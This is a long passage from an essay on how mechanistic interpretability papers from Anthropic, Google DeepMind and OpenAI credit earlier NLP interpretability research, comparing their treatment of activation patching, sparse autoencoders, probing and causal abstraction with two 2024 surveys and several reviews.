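The authors open the related-work section by recommending a recent review of open problems in the field, then refer readers to Anthropic's earlier papers for the foundational topics "rather than recapitulate that discussion". But they cover causal methods that NLP researchers helped to develop more fully than the 2023 paper did. They list causal mediation analysis, activation patching and distributed alignment search among the most common techniques for tracing causes inside a network. Distributed alignment search, which comes from Atticus Geiger's group, looks for directions in the activations that match a variable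 in a proposed algorithm. The authors said that such methods generally don't yield the simple additive connection strengths they wanted. They described their substitute model as similar in spirit to causal abstraction, the theory behind Geiger's work, except that causal abstraction usually requires the researcher to specify a task in advance.

BERTology had its own subsection in 2021 but now gets one sentence, which describes a long line of research using attention patterns and probing and points to a survey. This may be partly because the new method explains least about attention heads, which were among BERTology's main subjects. To make the connections additive, Ameisen and colleagues had to hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so their graphs don't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. In their example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt".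 The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it leaves out how the induction head finds the word after "Aunt". The researchers conceded that this could count as a step backwards from their earlier methods.

The acknowledgments suggest more contact between the communities. They list 35 people who reviewed an early version of the manuscript, including Yaniv Nikankin and Yonatan Belinkov, who had complained about representation engineering in 2023. But the list also includes Leo Gao, János Kramár and other researchers from the mechanistic interpretability community. The acknowledgments of the 2021 paper had already included Samuel Bowman, a contributor to the first BlackboxNLP workshop.

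Ameisen and colleagues also discuss Nikankin's research in the body of their paper. Nikankin, Belinkov and colleagues had found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules rather than one general procedure. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for rules of the same kind, such as "say something ending in a 5" and "say something around 50". They credited Nikankin with identifying these heuristics before them. They also showed how the rules connect, in what they called a "graph of heuristics". Some features act as entries in a lookup table, for instance for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and these feed into features for sums that end in 5.

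Nikankin's paper is the clearest case in the three Anthropic papers of a result from NLP researchers contributing to the main findings. But it is recent, and the complaint was mostly about older papers. It is unclear whether it shaped the experiment or only the interpretation, since a team looking for a simple, structured task could easily have chosen addition anyway. The latest of the three Anthropic papers is from March 2025, so they can't show whether Anthropic's citation habits have changed since then.

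### Two Google DeepMind papers on patching

Google DeepMind provides a closer comparison because two of its papers, published within eight months of each other, cover the same technique and share four authors. In the first, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (July 2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model, having identified the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the matching letter.

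They cited a 2022 study of a circuit in GPT-2 and ROME, a paper on editing facts, to illustrate activation patching. They also cited Judea Pearl, noting that the general idea exists in causal inference research. They did not cite the gender bias study by Vig's team or any of the other nine works on the checklist.

A score of zero makes the paper look more isolated from NLP than it is. The authors needed to measure how much each component contributes directly to the model's answer. For a component whose output on prompt p is f(p), they calculated

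Δ = W_U f(p) / RMS

where W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token, and RMS is a scaling factor. By this measure, 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect: 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers. The calculation assumes that one can read the output of an internal component as if it were the model's final output. For this assumption the authors cited papers by the NLP researchers Mor Geva, Guy Dar, Ori Ram and their colleagues, along with a LessWrong post from 2020. Belinkov is a co-author of Ram's paper.

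Lieberum and colleagues called this a key assumption of their analysis, so they relied on NLP research as well as mentioning it. They also named distributed alignment search as the method most similar to one of their own, and discussed the trade-off between the two. Geiger's method searches for a direction that fits a hypothesis, which risks finding one that fits only by accident. The DeepMind team first looked for the directions along which activations vary most and then tested what they meant, which lowers that risk but can miss important directions. They also cited both causal scrubbing and Geiger's work on causal abstraction, and pointed to a comparison of the two. Redwood Research's original post on causal scrubbing had not connected them.

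The second paper is about patching itself. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, wanted to make the technique affordable on large models. Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for each component tested. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher might want to patch. A quicker method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change:

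estimated effect = (n(x_noise) − n(x_clean)) · ∂L/∂n

Here n(x_clean) is a component's activation on the original prompt, n(x_noise) is its activation on the altered one, and L measures the behaviour of interest. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run give an estimate for every component at once. The paper describes two situations in which the estimate makes an important component appear to have no effect, and proposes a fix for each. Even without the fixes, attribution patching beat the other fast methods tested.

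The second DeepMind paper, whose four authors had all worked on the Chinchilla paper, gives patching a longer history than that paper did. It describes patching as "also known as causal mediation analysis" and traces that idea to work by James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992 and by Pearl in 2001. It cites Vig's team and, in a separate paragraph, discusses the work of Geiger's group from 2020 onwards, so it scores two on the checklist. It also cites a 2021 ACL paper on how language models make verbs agree with their subjects and a paper from the 2020 BlackboxNLP workshop. The origin it gives for patching is older than the one in the 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, who is an author of both DeepMind papers.

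The complaints may have contributed to this, but a paper devoted to patching also has more reason to explain where patching came from than a paper that applies it to multiple-choice questions. The credit is also brief, since Vig's study is one of 22 works in a list of papers that have used the technique, and the text doesn't identify it as an early example. Research on pruning, in which engineers remove the parts of a network that matter least, more clearly shaped the method. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged that pruning researchers had used similar gradient estimates, citing, among others, Paul Michel and colleagues, who removed attention heads from language models in 2019, the same year that Voita's team did so in a translation model.

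A missing citation doesn't always mean that researchers were unaware of earlier work, as the second paper shows. The first of the two failures occurs when a head's attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all of it goes to one token. A small change then barely affects the attention pattern, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter a great deal. Elhage and colleagues had described this problem in their 2021 related-work section, warning that a gradient-based method could overlook the word that determines where an induction head attends. Kramár and colleagues demonstrated the failure in practice and fixed it by recalculating the attention pattern exactly, but they didn't cite the 2021 paper. Nanda co-wrote both papers, so ignorance can't explain the omission. If NLP researchers had made the observation first, the same omission would have looked like another case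 of one community ignoring the other.

Google DeepMind has also released sparse autoencoders that NLP researchers can use directly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open language model Gemma 2, and selected layers of a 27-billion-parameter version. The team released the autoencoders because the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. The paper appeared at BlackboxNLP, according to a reference in *Group-SAE* (2024). Google has since released a second set for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes. Researchers in either community can now test the same autoencoders, though this doesn't guarantee that they will read each other's work.

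### OpenAI's sparse autoencoders

OpenAI's main paper on sparse autoencoders presents their history quite differently from Anthropic's. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million directions (which they call latents) on GPT-4's activations. Their related-work section starts with signal processing in 1993, continues through neuroscience and image research, and reaches language models with Yun's 2021 paper. It omits *SPINE* and the other work on word embeddings. The paper scores zero on the checklist.

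The team cited *Towards Monosemanticity*, which lists the missing work, and thanked its first author, Trenton Bricken, for feedback on an earlier version of their manuscript. They knew the paper well, yet left out these precedents eight months after Anthropic had named them. Each team writes its own history of a method, so related-work sections don't automatically include what earlier ones found. This team wrote a history of sparse coding, in which word embeddings are peripheral.

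That choice is defensible, because the older research supplied the main idea. The usual penalty on the total strength of the active latents pushes every activation towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues instead used

z = TopK(W(x − b))

where x is the activation vector, b is a learned offset, W is a learned matrix, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly, so the training no longer needs the penalty. The method comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. Bricken and colleagues had given that same paper one sentence in their discussion of disentanglement. The contrast between the two papers is a good example of the difference between mentioning a work and using it. It also shows that a background citation can point to a method worth trying, which is one practical reason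 to want more of them.

Research on BERT did influence how Gao and colleagues at OpenAI evaluated their results. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned in 2021 of an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron seems to have a clear meaning that turns out to be wrong. The OpenAI team applied the warning to explanations that are too broad. One feature responded to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted a response to every "stop" still got a high score under an earlier OpenAI method, because the score depended mostly on covering the cases where the feature was active. The team therefore also measured how often an explanation predicted activity that didn't occur. Bolukbasi's paper isn't on the checklist, so the score of zero doesn't reflect this influence.

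A simple count of citations to NLP researchers could overstate how much the OpenAI paper draws on NLP research analysing language models. The count would be fairly high, but hardly any of the cited papers concern that subject. One, by Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues, whose names are familiar from BERTology, presents a set of questions for testing reading comprehension, and the OpenAI team apparently needed it only for test data. The reference list includes several other NLP datasets too.

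### Probes as a yardstick and as a rival

The same OpenAI paper relies on probing, though it cites none of the probing works on the checklist. The authors wanted to know whether their autoencoders had found features that a good autoencoder ought to find, such as the sentiment of a text or the language it is in. They collected 61 datasets in which each example has a yes-or-no label. For each dataset, they trained a separate small classifier on every latent and kept the best result:

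probe loss = min over i, w, b of −E[y log σ(wzᵢ + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b))]

Here, zᵢ is the value of latent i before the activation function, y is the correct label (1 or 0), w and b are the two numbers the classifier learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. A low loss means a single latent predicts the label well. TopK autoencoders generally did better on this test than the older kind, and both did much better than individual dimensions of the residual stream.

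Gao and colleagues cited Gurnee's sparse probing paper, which Nanda co-authored, for their method. Two works on the checklist are also relevant. In 2019, Dalvi's team looked for single neurons tied to particular properties, much as Gao's team looked for single latents. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are relevant to how far the results can be trusted. A classifier with two parameters can't memorise much, which removes one of the usual worries about probes. But the search covers every latent in the dictionary, and with millions to choose from, one could match a small dataset partly by luck. Repeating the search with arbitrary labels would show how much luck contributes. Gao and colleagues did acknowledge that their measure was noisy and depended on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

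The OpenAI team compared each latent with one dimension of the residual stream at a time, whereas an ordinary linear probe combines all the dimensions. Their result shows that latents are better units than raw dimensions, but not that someone who wants to detect a concept should train a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford, made that comparison directly. It tested how well methods could detect whether a text contains a given concept and steer a model into writing about it, using the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the autoencoders from Gemma Scope. One of the best detection methods simply takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the difference as a direction. For steering, asking the model in the prompt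 worked better than any method that altered its activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. Geiger and Christopher Potts were coauthors, so researchers from the NLP side were testing the other community's main tool against simple alternatives.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. When it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, linear probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests that weren't in the training data. A classifier that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data, and classifiers that used several features did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That month, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic also listed poor performance on classification and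 steering among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders.

These tests are the strongest evidence that the older methods still had practical value for the newer community. Anthropic's team had put linear probes aside as a topic in 2021, but sparse autoencoders later failed to beat them as a baseline. A lab that had made this comparison in 2023 might have put fewer resources into autoencoders for detecting known concepts. The tests show that the newer community took up the method, but they don't show that it also took up the research on the method's pitfalls.

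The tests also favour probes in one respect, because a benchmark built from a list of known concepts doesn't measure whether a method can find unexpected ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what a researcher has already thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues defended their approach on these grounds. They had expected their small model to have a feature for base64 text, but not several separate features for different kinds of base64.

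## Surveys that put both literatures in one framework

In their short related-work sections, the labs credited different earlier work for the same methods. Two surveys published in 2024 had room to cover both literatures, and each proposed a common language for them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the methods of both communities in a single mathematical notation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by the part of the network that a researcher changes.

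The primer's four authors worked at Meta and at universities in Barcelona and Groningen, and they presented it as a contribution to NLP. The other survey had a more mixed group of 13 authors, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Yonatan Belinkov, who had complained in 2023 that a safety paper neglected five years of work.

### One notation for the whole model

Earlier surveys of interpretability in NLP had mostly covered BERT and similar models. Ferrando and colleagues concentrated on models that predict the next word, the kind that Anthropic's team had studied in 2021, and adopted that team's picture of the residual stream as a running total. In their notation, xⱼ is the vector for the token at position j. An attention head at position i adds

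Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

to the total. Here aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j, and W_OV is a learned matrix that turns the vector at j into whatever the head copies across.

The primer credits this way of writing attention to two papers from 2021, one from Anthropic and one by the NLP researcher Goro Kobayashi and colleagues. The formula also shows why attention weights can mislead, which NLP researchers had debated for years. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "the" and 20% to "report", but the vector xⱼ W_OV has a length of 0.5 for "the" and 4 for "report". The head then adds a vector of length 0.3 from "the" and one of length 0.8 from "report", so the word with less attention has more influence. Anthropic's researchers call the multiplication by W_OV the "OV circuit", and NLP researchers had been measuring the length of the vector it produces.

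The primer takes its description of feedforward layers, which the labs usually call MLP layers, from Mor Geva's NLP research. Each neuron detects a pattern in its input and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. Because heads and neurons both add to the residual stream, the model's final scores can also be split into a sum with one term per component, as in DeepMind's study of Chinchilla. The split is exact only if the model's normalisation step, which rescales each vector, is treated as multiplication by a constant, an approach the primer also takes from Kobayashi.

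Ferrando and colleagues then divide interpretability methods into those that locate the words or components responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information in an activation. This groups together methods that the communities had kept apart. The primer treats component analysis and the descendants of saliency maps as two ways to locate behaviour, although Olah had wanted to distance circuit analysis from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite DeepMind's work on attribution patching to show that the mechanistic interpretability community had itself gone back to gradients by then.

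Decoding covers probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. Probes and autoencoders are both used to find meaningful directions in a model's activations, but only probes need labelled examples. Saphra and Wiegreffe likewise describe sparse autoencoders as a kind of unsupervised probe, and argue that many old criticisms of probing apply to them. Researchers who accept this grouping therefore have a reason to read Hewitt and Liang on probing before training an autoencoder.

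### Why a model writes "has" and not "have"

The primer's opening diagram shows a model continuing "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" instead of "have". The model has to match the verb to "report", even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer. Ferrando and colleagues use the sentence only to illustrate the plan of their survey, but it is convenient for comparing the tools they describe. The numbers below are illustrative.

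Input attribution estimates how much each word matters. In 2022, the NLP researchers Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig adapted it to compare two possible continuations:

score of word i = ‖∇ᵢ (f_has − f_have)‖

The terms f_has and f_have are logits, the scores a model gives candidate words before converting those scores into probabilities. The gradient ∇ᵢ measures how much the difference between the two logits would change if the vector for word i changed slightly. Without the subtraction, the result would mix the word's effect on the choice between "has" and "have" with its effect on whether the model predicts a verb at all.

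If "report" scores 0.9, "Impressionists" 0.5 and every other word less than 0.1, the choice depends mainly on the two nouns. But the score is a length, so it is never negative and can't show that "report" favours "has" while "Impressionists" favours "have". Another method in the primer multiplies the gradient by the word's own vector, which gives an estimate with a sign.

A method built on Anthropic's picture of the residual stream instead divides the preference among the model's components:

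contribution of component c = f_c · (w_has − w_have)

Here f_c is the vector the component adds at the last position, and w_has and w_have are the directions the model uses to score the two verbs. In a hypothetical tiny model, head A attends to "report" and contributes +2.1, head B attends to "Impressionists" and contributes −0.8, the feedforward layer contributes +0.5, and the original vector for the last word contributes −0.3. The total is 1.5, which makes "has" about 4.5 times as likely as "have" (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5).

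The two results complement each other. The gradient identifies the nouns that matter, and the split identifies the heads that carry their influence to the end of the sentence. However, the split counts only what a component adds directly to the output. If a head in an earlier layer marked "report" as the subject, and head A relied on that mark to find it, the earlier head could score zero despite being essential.

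Among the decoding tools, a probe could test whether the vector at "Impressionists" encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. The logit lens, which scores words from a half-finished vector as if it were the model's final one, could show the layer at which "has" overtakes "have". The logit lens comes from a 2020 LessWrong post, and Geva's group published related work in 2022. Ferrando and colleagues also review evidence of individual neurons that influence whether a verb is singular or plural.

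None of these four measurements changes anything inside the network, so they can suggest a cause but can't confirm one. The primer covers activation patching for that purpose, and Mueller and colleagues make it the basis of their survey.

### Causal mediation with numbers

A mediator lies between a cause and its effect and transmits some of the cause's influence. In a neural network, the input is the cause, the output is the effect, and every component in between is a possible mediator. Mueller and colleagues begin with the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Interpretability researchers can test for this dependence by running the same network again with one activation changed.

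The survey's example is the input "The key", after which a model should prefer "is" to "are". Let m be the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". The researcher records a neuron's normal value, z₁, then runs the model on "The keys" and records the neuron's value there, z₂. The neuron's indirect effect is

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the original input, "The key", and "do" means that the researcher sets the value by force.

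Suppose the model normally gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" a probability of 0.10, so m is 0.50. When the researcher replaces the neuron's value with its value from "The keys", the probabilities become 0.40 and 0.25, and m falls to 0.15. The indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. To judge whether that is large, the researcher can change the entire input to "The keys". If m is then −0.50, the total effect is 1.00, and the neuron's effect is about a third of the total.

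The effects of different components needn't add up to the total, because components interact. When a researcher disables one attention head, others sometimes compensate, which makes the first head appear less important than it was. Researchers can also measure the direct effect, meaning the influence that bypasses the neuron, by switching the input to "The keys" while holding the neuron at its value from "The key". Vig's team measured both direct and indirect effects in 2020, but later studies have rarely reported the direct one.

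The result also depends on where the replacement value comes from. A closely matched input such as "The keys" isolates grammatical number, but it misses components that help with the task in other ways, and someone has to write the matched pairs. Setting the neuron to zero or to its average value needs no pairs and finds more components, but some of them are irrelevant. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it might make "is" less likely after "The dog", but we would learn nothing general about how the model handles agreement. A neuron's normal resting value may also not be zero, so setting it to zero can give the network an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

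### Choosing a unit and finding it

The formula for the indirect effect works for any mediator, so Mueller and colleagues can use it to compare studies that otherwise have little in common. They classify each study by the type of unit its researchers intervened on and how those researchers found the relevant units.

| Unit | Advantage | Disadvantage | Usual way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | So few that even slow methods are practical | Contains many kinds of information at once | Test every layer |
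| Neuron | Small and easy to list | Often responds to several unrelated things | Test every neuron |
| Attention head | Far fewer than neurons; captures relations between words | Nearly always has more than one function | Test every head |
| Direction | Often has a single meaning | Infinitely many, and finding one requires extra learned parameters | Train a probe or a sparse autoencoder |
| Subspace of several dimensions | Can hold a concept spread across many neurons | Hard to find without a hypothesis, labelled data or a lot of computing power | Fit it to a proposed causal model |

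A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations, such as 0.8 times one plus 0.3 times another. The weights are not part of the original network, so researchers have to learn them through training, which may introduce errors. Sets of neurons avoid this problem, but the number of possible sets grows quickly, and 20 neurons already form more than a million.

The classification places work from the two communities in the same categories. Vig's team studied the role of attention heads in gender bias, and Olsson's team studied their role in repeated patterns. Elazar's team removed directions that encode a linguistic property, and in 2024 Anthropic added a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to one of its Claude models. Both experiments altered directions in a model's activations to see how its output changed, and a researcher planning either one could learn from the other.

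Search methods differ mainly in how much the researcher must know beforehand. Testing every neuron requires no theory, but it takes at least one run of the model per neuron. Attribution patching is much faster. Mueller and colleagues don't count it as causal, because it estimates the result of an intervention without performing one. Probes require labelled examples, and alignment methods like those of Geiger's group require a hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses.

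Researchers can miss what a model is doing if they start with the wrong hypothesis. Those who first studied a network trained on the board game Othello looked for a record of which squares held black pieces and which held white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move, so its description of the board flips every turn. Mueller and colleagues use this case to argue for unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders, which don't require anyone to guess the right concept first.

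The survey also argues that an autoencoder finds only correlations. A feature may be active whenever a text mentions a concept without influencing the output, so researchers still have to intervene on the feature to test its effect. NLP researchers had reached the same conclusion about probes several years earlier, and the survey cites Hewitt and Liang, Elazar et al., and Belinkov for it.

The two surveys define "neuron" differently, though both set out to clarify the field's vocabulary. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for a value that has passed through a feedforward layer's activation function, while Mueller and colleagues use it for any single dimension of any activation vector. A dimension of the residual stream is therefore a neuron only under Mueller and colleagues' definition.

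Habit and software also lead researchers to keep using the same units. Mueller and colleagues observe that TransformerLens, a library that Nanda helped create, makes it easy to intervene on neurons, heads and layers. Pyvene, a library whose authors include Geiger and Christopher Potts, is designed for subspaces. Mueller and colleagues also complain that most studies compare a new method only with others that use the same unit. AxBench, the Stanford benchmark on which simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, made a broader comparison the following year.

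### Who first patched activations

The survey by Mueller and colleagues also has a long historical section, which is relevant to where activation patching began. Nanda's 2022 guide traced it to ROME, while Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the 2020 studies by Vig's team and Geiger's team. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that Nanda classified patching as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME, which he had credited as its source.

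Mueller and colleagues cite Vig's study for activation patching and use a separate name, "causal tracing", for ROME's version. They say Vig's study popularised causal methods and encouraged later attempts to trace behaviour to particular neurons and heads. Belinkov and David Bau helped write both ROME and the survey. Unlike Belinkov, Bau had not worked on Vig's study, so his agreement is good evidence that Nanda's attribution was a mistake rather than a reasonable difference of opinion.

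The survey doesn't completely settle the matter, because it omits Geiger's 2020 paper and cites that group's work only from 2021 onwards. It also describes several interventions from before 2020. In a paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe on a language model and used the probe's gradients to adjust the model's activations. Others forced neurons on or off in word vectors, image generators and translation systems. These experiments changed activations without copying them from a run on a different input, so they are precursors to patching rather than examples of it. The technique that Nanda described still dates from 2020.

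The mistake was easy to make because each group used a different name for the technique. Vig's team called it causal mediation analysis, Geiger's team called it interchange interventions, and the ROME team called it causal tracing. Someone who searched for "activation patching" in 2022 could have missed all three. Ferrando and colleagues list alternative names in a footnote, which may do more to prevent the mistake than another argument over who came first.

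Mueller and colleagues extend the history well beyond patching, including several precedents that Stephen Casper had raised in 2023. Their survey traces attempts to extract rules and decision trees from networks back to the 1990s. It discusses sparse autoencoders under "feature disentanglement", citing Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. On neurons that respond to unrelated things, it cites Sanjeev Arora's work on word vectors.

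It even describes the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, as arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. David Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every weight and activation of a small network to see what rule it had learned. The comparison is fair, though it stretches the term a long way, because they were trying to work out a network's algorithm from its parts, which is how Anthropic's researchers described their aim 35 years later.

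### What causal abstraction adds

Mediation analysis can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. Both surveys therefore also cover causal abstraction, the theory behind the work of Geiger's group. It compares the network with a simpler causal model and sets out when that model is a faithful summary. A simpler model is needed because a full description of the network, with every activation, would explain nothing to a human reader.

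For the earlier example, "A report about the Impressionists", a simple causal model might have one internal variable, the number of the subject, which determines the verb. To test this model, a researcher looks for a subspace of the network's activations that could hold the variable. The researcher runs the network on "Two reports about the Impressionists", copies the contents of that subspace into the run on the original sentence, and checks whether "has" changes to "have". The nearest noun is the same in both sentences, so a rule based on the nearest noun would predict no change. If many such pairs are tested and the network gives the predicted verb for nearly all of them, the simple model is a good summary of how the network handles agreement, at least for sentences like these.

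Mueller and colleagues warn that one causal model can fit several verbal explanations, depending on the data. In the test above, the subject is always the first noun, so the subspace might hold the number of the first noun rather than that of the subject. Only sentences whose subject is not the first noun, such as "Near the paintings, a report", could show which it holds.

Causal abstraction also leads to a stricter idea of what an explanation must include. Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from cause to effect, and they note that mechanistic interpretability researchers don't generally hold themselves to that definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that requiring a complete path from input to output would exclude most early mechanistic interpretability work, and that few researchers have adopted the requirement. Under this requirement, induction heads would only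 partly explain how a model continues ABABA with B. A full explanation would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier token to predicting B.

A common framework is not necessarily neutral. By Mueller and colleagues' standard, some celebrated results from the safety community are incomplete, as are most probing studies from the NLP tradition, because a probe alone does not show a causal effect.

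### What the surveys cite and who uses them

The primer's main text cites eight of the ten works on the checklist, omitting Adi's probing study and *SPINE*, an early sparse autoencoder for word vectors. None of the scored lab papers cites more than two, though a broad survey ought to cite more than a report on one experiment.

The survey by Mueller and colleagues cites four of the ten works on the checklist: the papers by Hewitt and Liang, Vig's team and Elazar's team, and Belinkov's review of probing, which it cites as a 2021 preprint. The six missing works include the studies of attention heads by Clark's team and Voita's team, and Geiger's 2020 paper. Unfamiliarity can't explain all the omissions, because Belinkov co-wrote both the survey and two of the omitted works, Adi's study and Dalvi's study of individual neurons. The survey concentrates on causal methods, which Adi's study doesn't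 use. It also cites other papers by Dalvi and by Geiger, so the low score partly reflects how narrow the checklist is.

Neither survey's account includes *SPINE*. Mueller and colleagues begin their discussion of sparse autoencoders in language models with a forum report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, then turn to Cunningham's paper. Anthropic had named *SPINE* as a precedent in October 2023, so on this point a safety lab gave a fuller history than a survey co-written by Belinkov.

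There is some evidence that people teach with the primer. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) wrote *Formulation*, a set of notes for an October 2024 class, posted on the website of David Bau's lab at Northeastern University. They assigned the primer alongside Anthropic's 2021 paper and a paper by Guy Dar, Geva and colleagues that extends a similar analysis to every weight matrix in a transformer. Students could thus see an NLP group building on Anthropic's work, and the primer gave them notation for both papers.

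The primer writes vectors as rows and multiplies them by matrices on the right, whereas Anthropic's paper puts the matrices on the left. Loftus and colleagues warned that mathematicians would find the primer's convention confusing, and they asked students whether the primer's precise style was clearer than the intuitive style of Anthropic's paper.

The class covered only the primer's first two sections, which describe the components of a transformer. The review of interpretability methods, which contains most of the older NLP literature, comes later. A student could therefore learn the common notation from this class without encountering Hewitt and Liang or Vig's team. The class also came from a lab whose leader had co-written the other survey, so it is weak evidence that either survey has reached people outside that circle.

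It is harder to tell whether the safety labs cite these surveys or the older works behind them. The DeepMind paper that cited both Vig's team and Geiger's group appeared in March 2024, two months before the primer and five months before the survey by Mueller and colleagues, so neither survey could have prompted those citations. OpenAI's paper on sparse autoencoders came out a month after the primer, which left little time for the primer to influence it.

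Of the lab papers compared above, only Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, from March 2025, came out late enough to draw on both surveys. Its related-work section recommends a different review, though the paper may cite either survey elsewhere. If later lab papers cite the surveys, the older works could even lose citations, because an author who cites the primer for the history of probing may see no need to cite Hewitt and Liang as well.

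## Reviews of mechanistic interpretability and the earlier work they cover

Ferrando's primer and Mueller's causal survey cover both mechanistic interpretability and older NLP research by design. But someone who searches for "mechanistic interpretability" may first find a review with that phrase in its title, and these reviews differ in how much of the older research they cover.

The forerunner of these reviews is *Toward Transparent AI*, by Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Casper drew on it for the 2023 complaint. Räuker's team called the subject "inner interpretability", a term broad enough to cover both communities. Later reviewers used the term "mechanistic interpretability" and so had to decide whether it included NLP research.

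Bereska and Gavves (2024), both at the University of Amsterdam, published the first of these later reviews, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, in April. They noted that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. They thanked Tom Lieberum, lead author of the Chinchilla study, and two of the causal survey's authors for comments. In July, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) published *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a guide for beginners such as new doctoral students. Four of the five authors worked at American universities and the fifth at Salesforce.

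*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the field's unsolved problems. Its 29 authors, the most of any review covered here, come from companies, nonprofits and universities. It appeared in January 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), from Wrocław University of Science and Technology, followed in November. It is written for readers who know explainable AI, the wider effort to make AI systems' decisions understandable.

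### Whether probing counts as mechanistic

Bereska and Gavves divide interpretability into four paradigms. Behavioural research compares a model's inputs with its outputs, and attributional research traces a prediction back to parts of the input. Concept-based research looks inside the model for concepts the researcher chose beforehand. Mechanistic research starts with neurons and connections and aims to explain the whole computation from the bottom up.

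Probing belongs to the concept-based paradigm in this scheme, as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but Bereska and Gavves also list it among mechanistic interpretability's core methods, many of which they say are older than the field. They say earlier researchers mostly probed for high-level concepts, such as linguistic ones, while mechanistic researchers probe to uncover a computation. They admit that this distinction by purpose isn't clear-cut. Adi's classifier for sentence length would be outside the field, but the same classifier would be inside it if someone trained it to work out how a model counts words.

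Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches within mechanistic interpretability: reverse engineering, which breaks a network into parts to work out what each part does, and concept-based interpretability, which starts with a concept and looks for the matching part. The second approach includes probes, and the Amsterdam review had treated it as a separate category alongside mechanistic interpretability.

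Rai and colleagues adopted the widest definition, Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical one, which covers any study of a model's internals. They also reported the complaint that many mechanistic studies were not new, and urged the community to make more use of related research from outside it. This passage relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, which came out three months after the first version of the review, so Rai's team must have added the passage in revision. It is one of the clearest cases of researchers changing a text in response to the complaint. However, the revision did not give probing a prominent place. In the chapter on techniques, sparse autoencoders, interventions and the logit lens family each have their own section, while probing shares one called "Others" with visualisation. Probing appears again later as a worked case study for beginners.

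Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Taken strictly, this would exclude a probe that only detects sentence length, because it doesn't explain an algorithm. But they accept that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic. They also describe all mechanistic methods as "top-down", whereas the Amsterdam review and Rai's team call the field bottom-up. Their introduction describes building upwards from neurons and circuits, so "top-down" is probably just a wording mistake.

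### Where the histories begin

Bereska and Gavves compare recent interpretability research to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only what people did, to cognitive neuroscience, which also studied the brain. They write that interpretability had relied mostly on black-box techniques and was now starting to look inside models. This is a poor description of research on language, where Adi's team examined the vectors inside networks in 2016 and Clark's team examined BERT's attention heads in 2019. Bereska and Gavves cover almost no BERTology, the study of how BERT works. They cite one well-known study of what BERT's layers encode, but not the work of Clark's team or Rogers's review of the subject.

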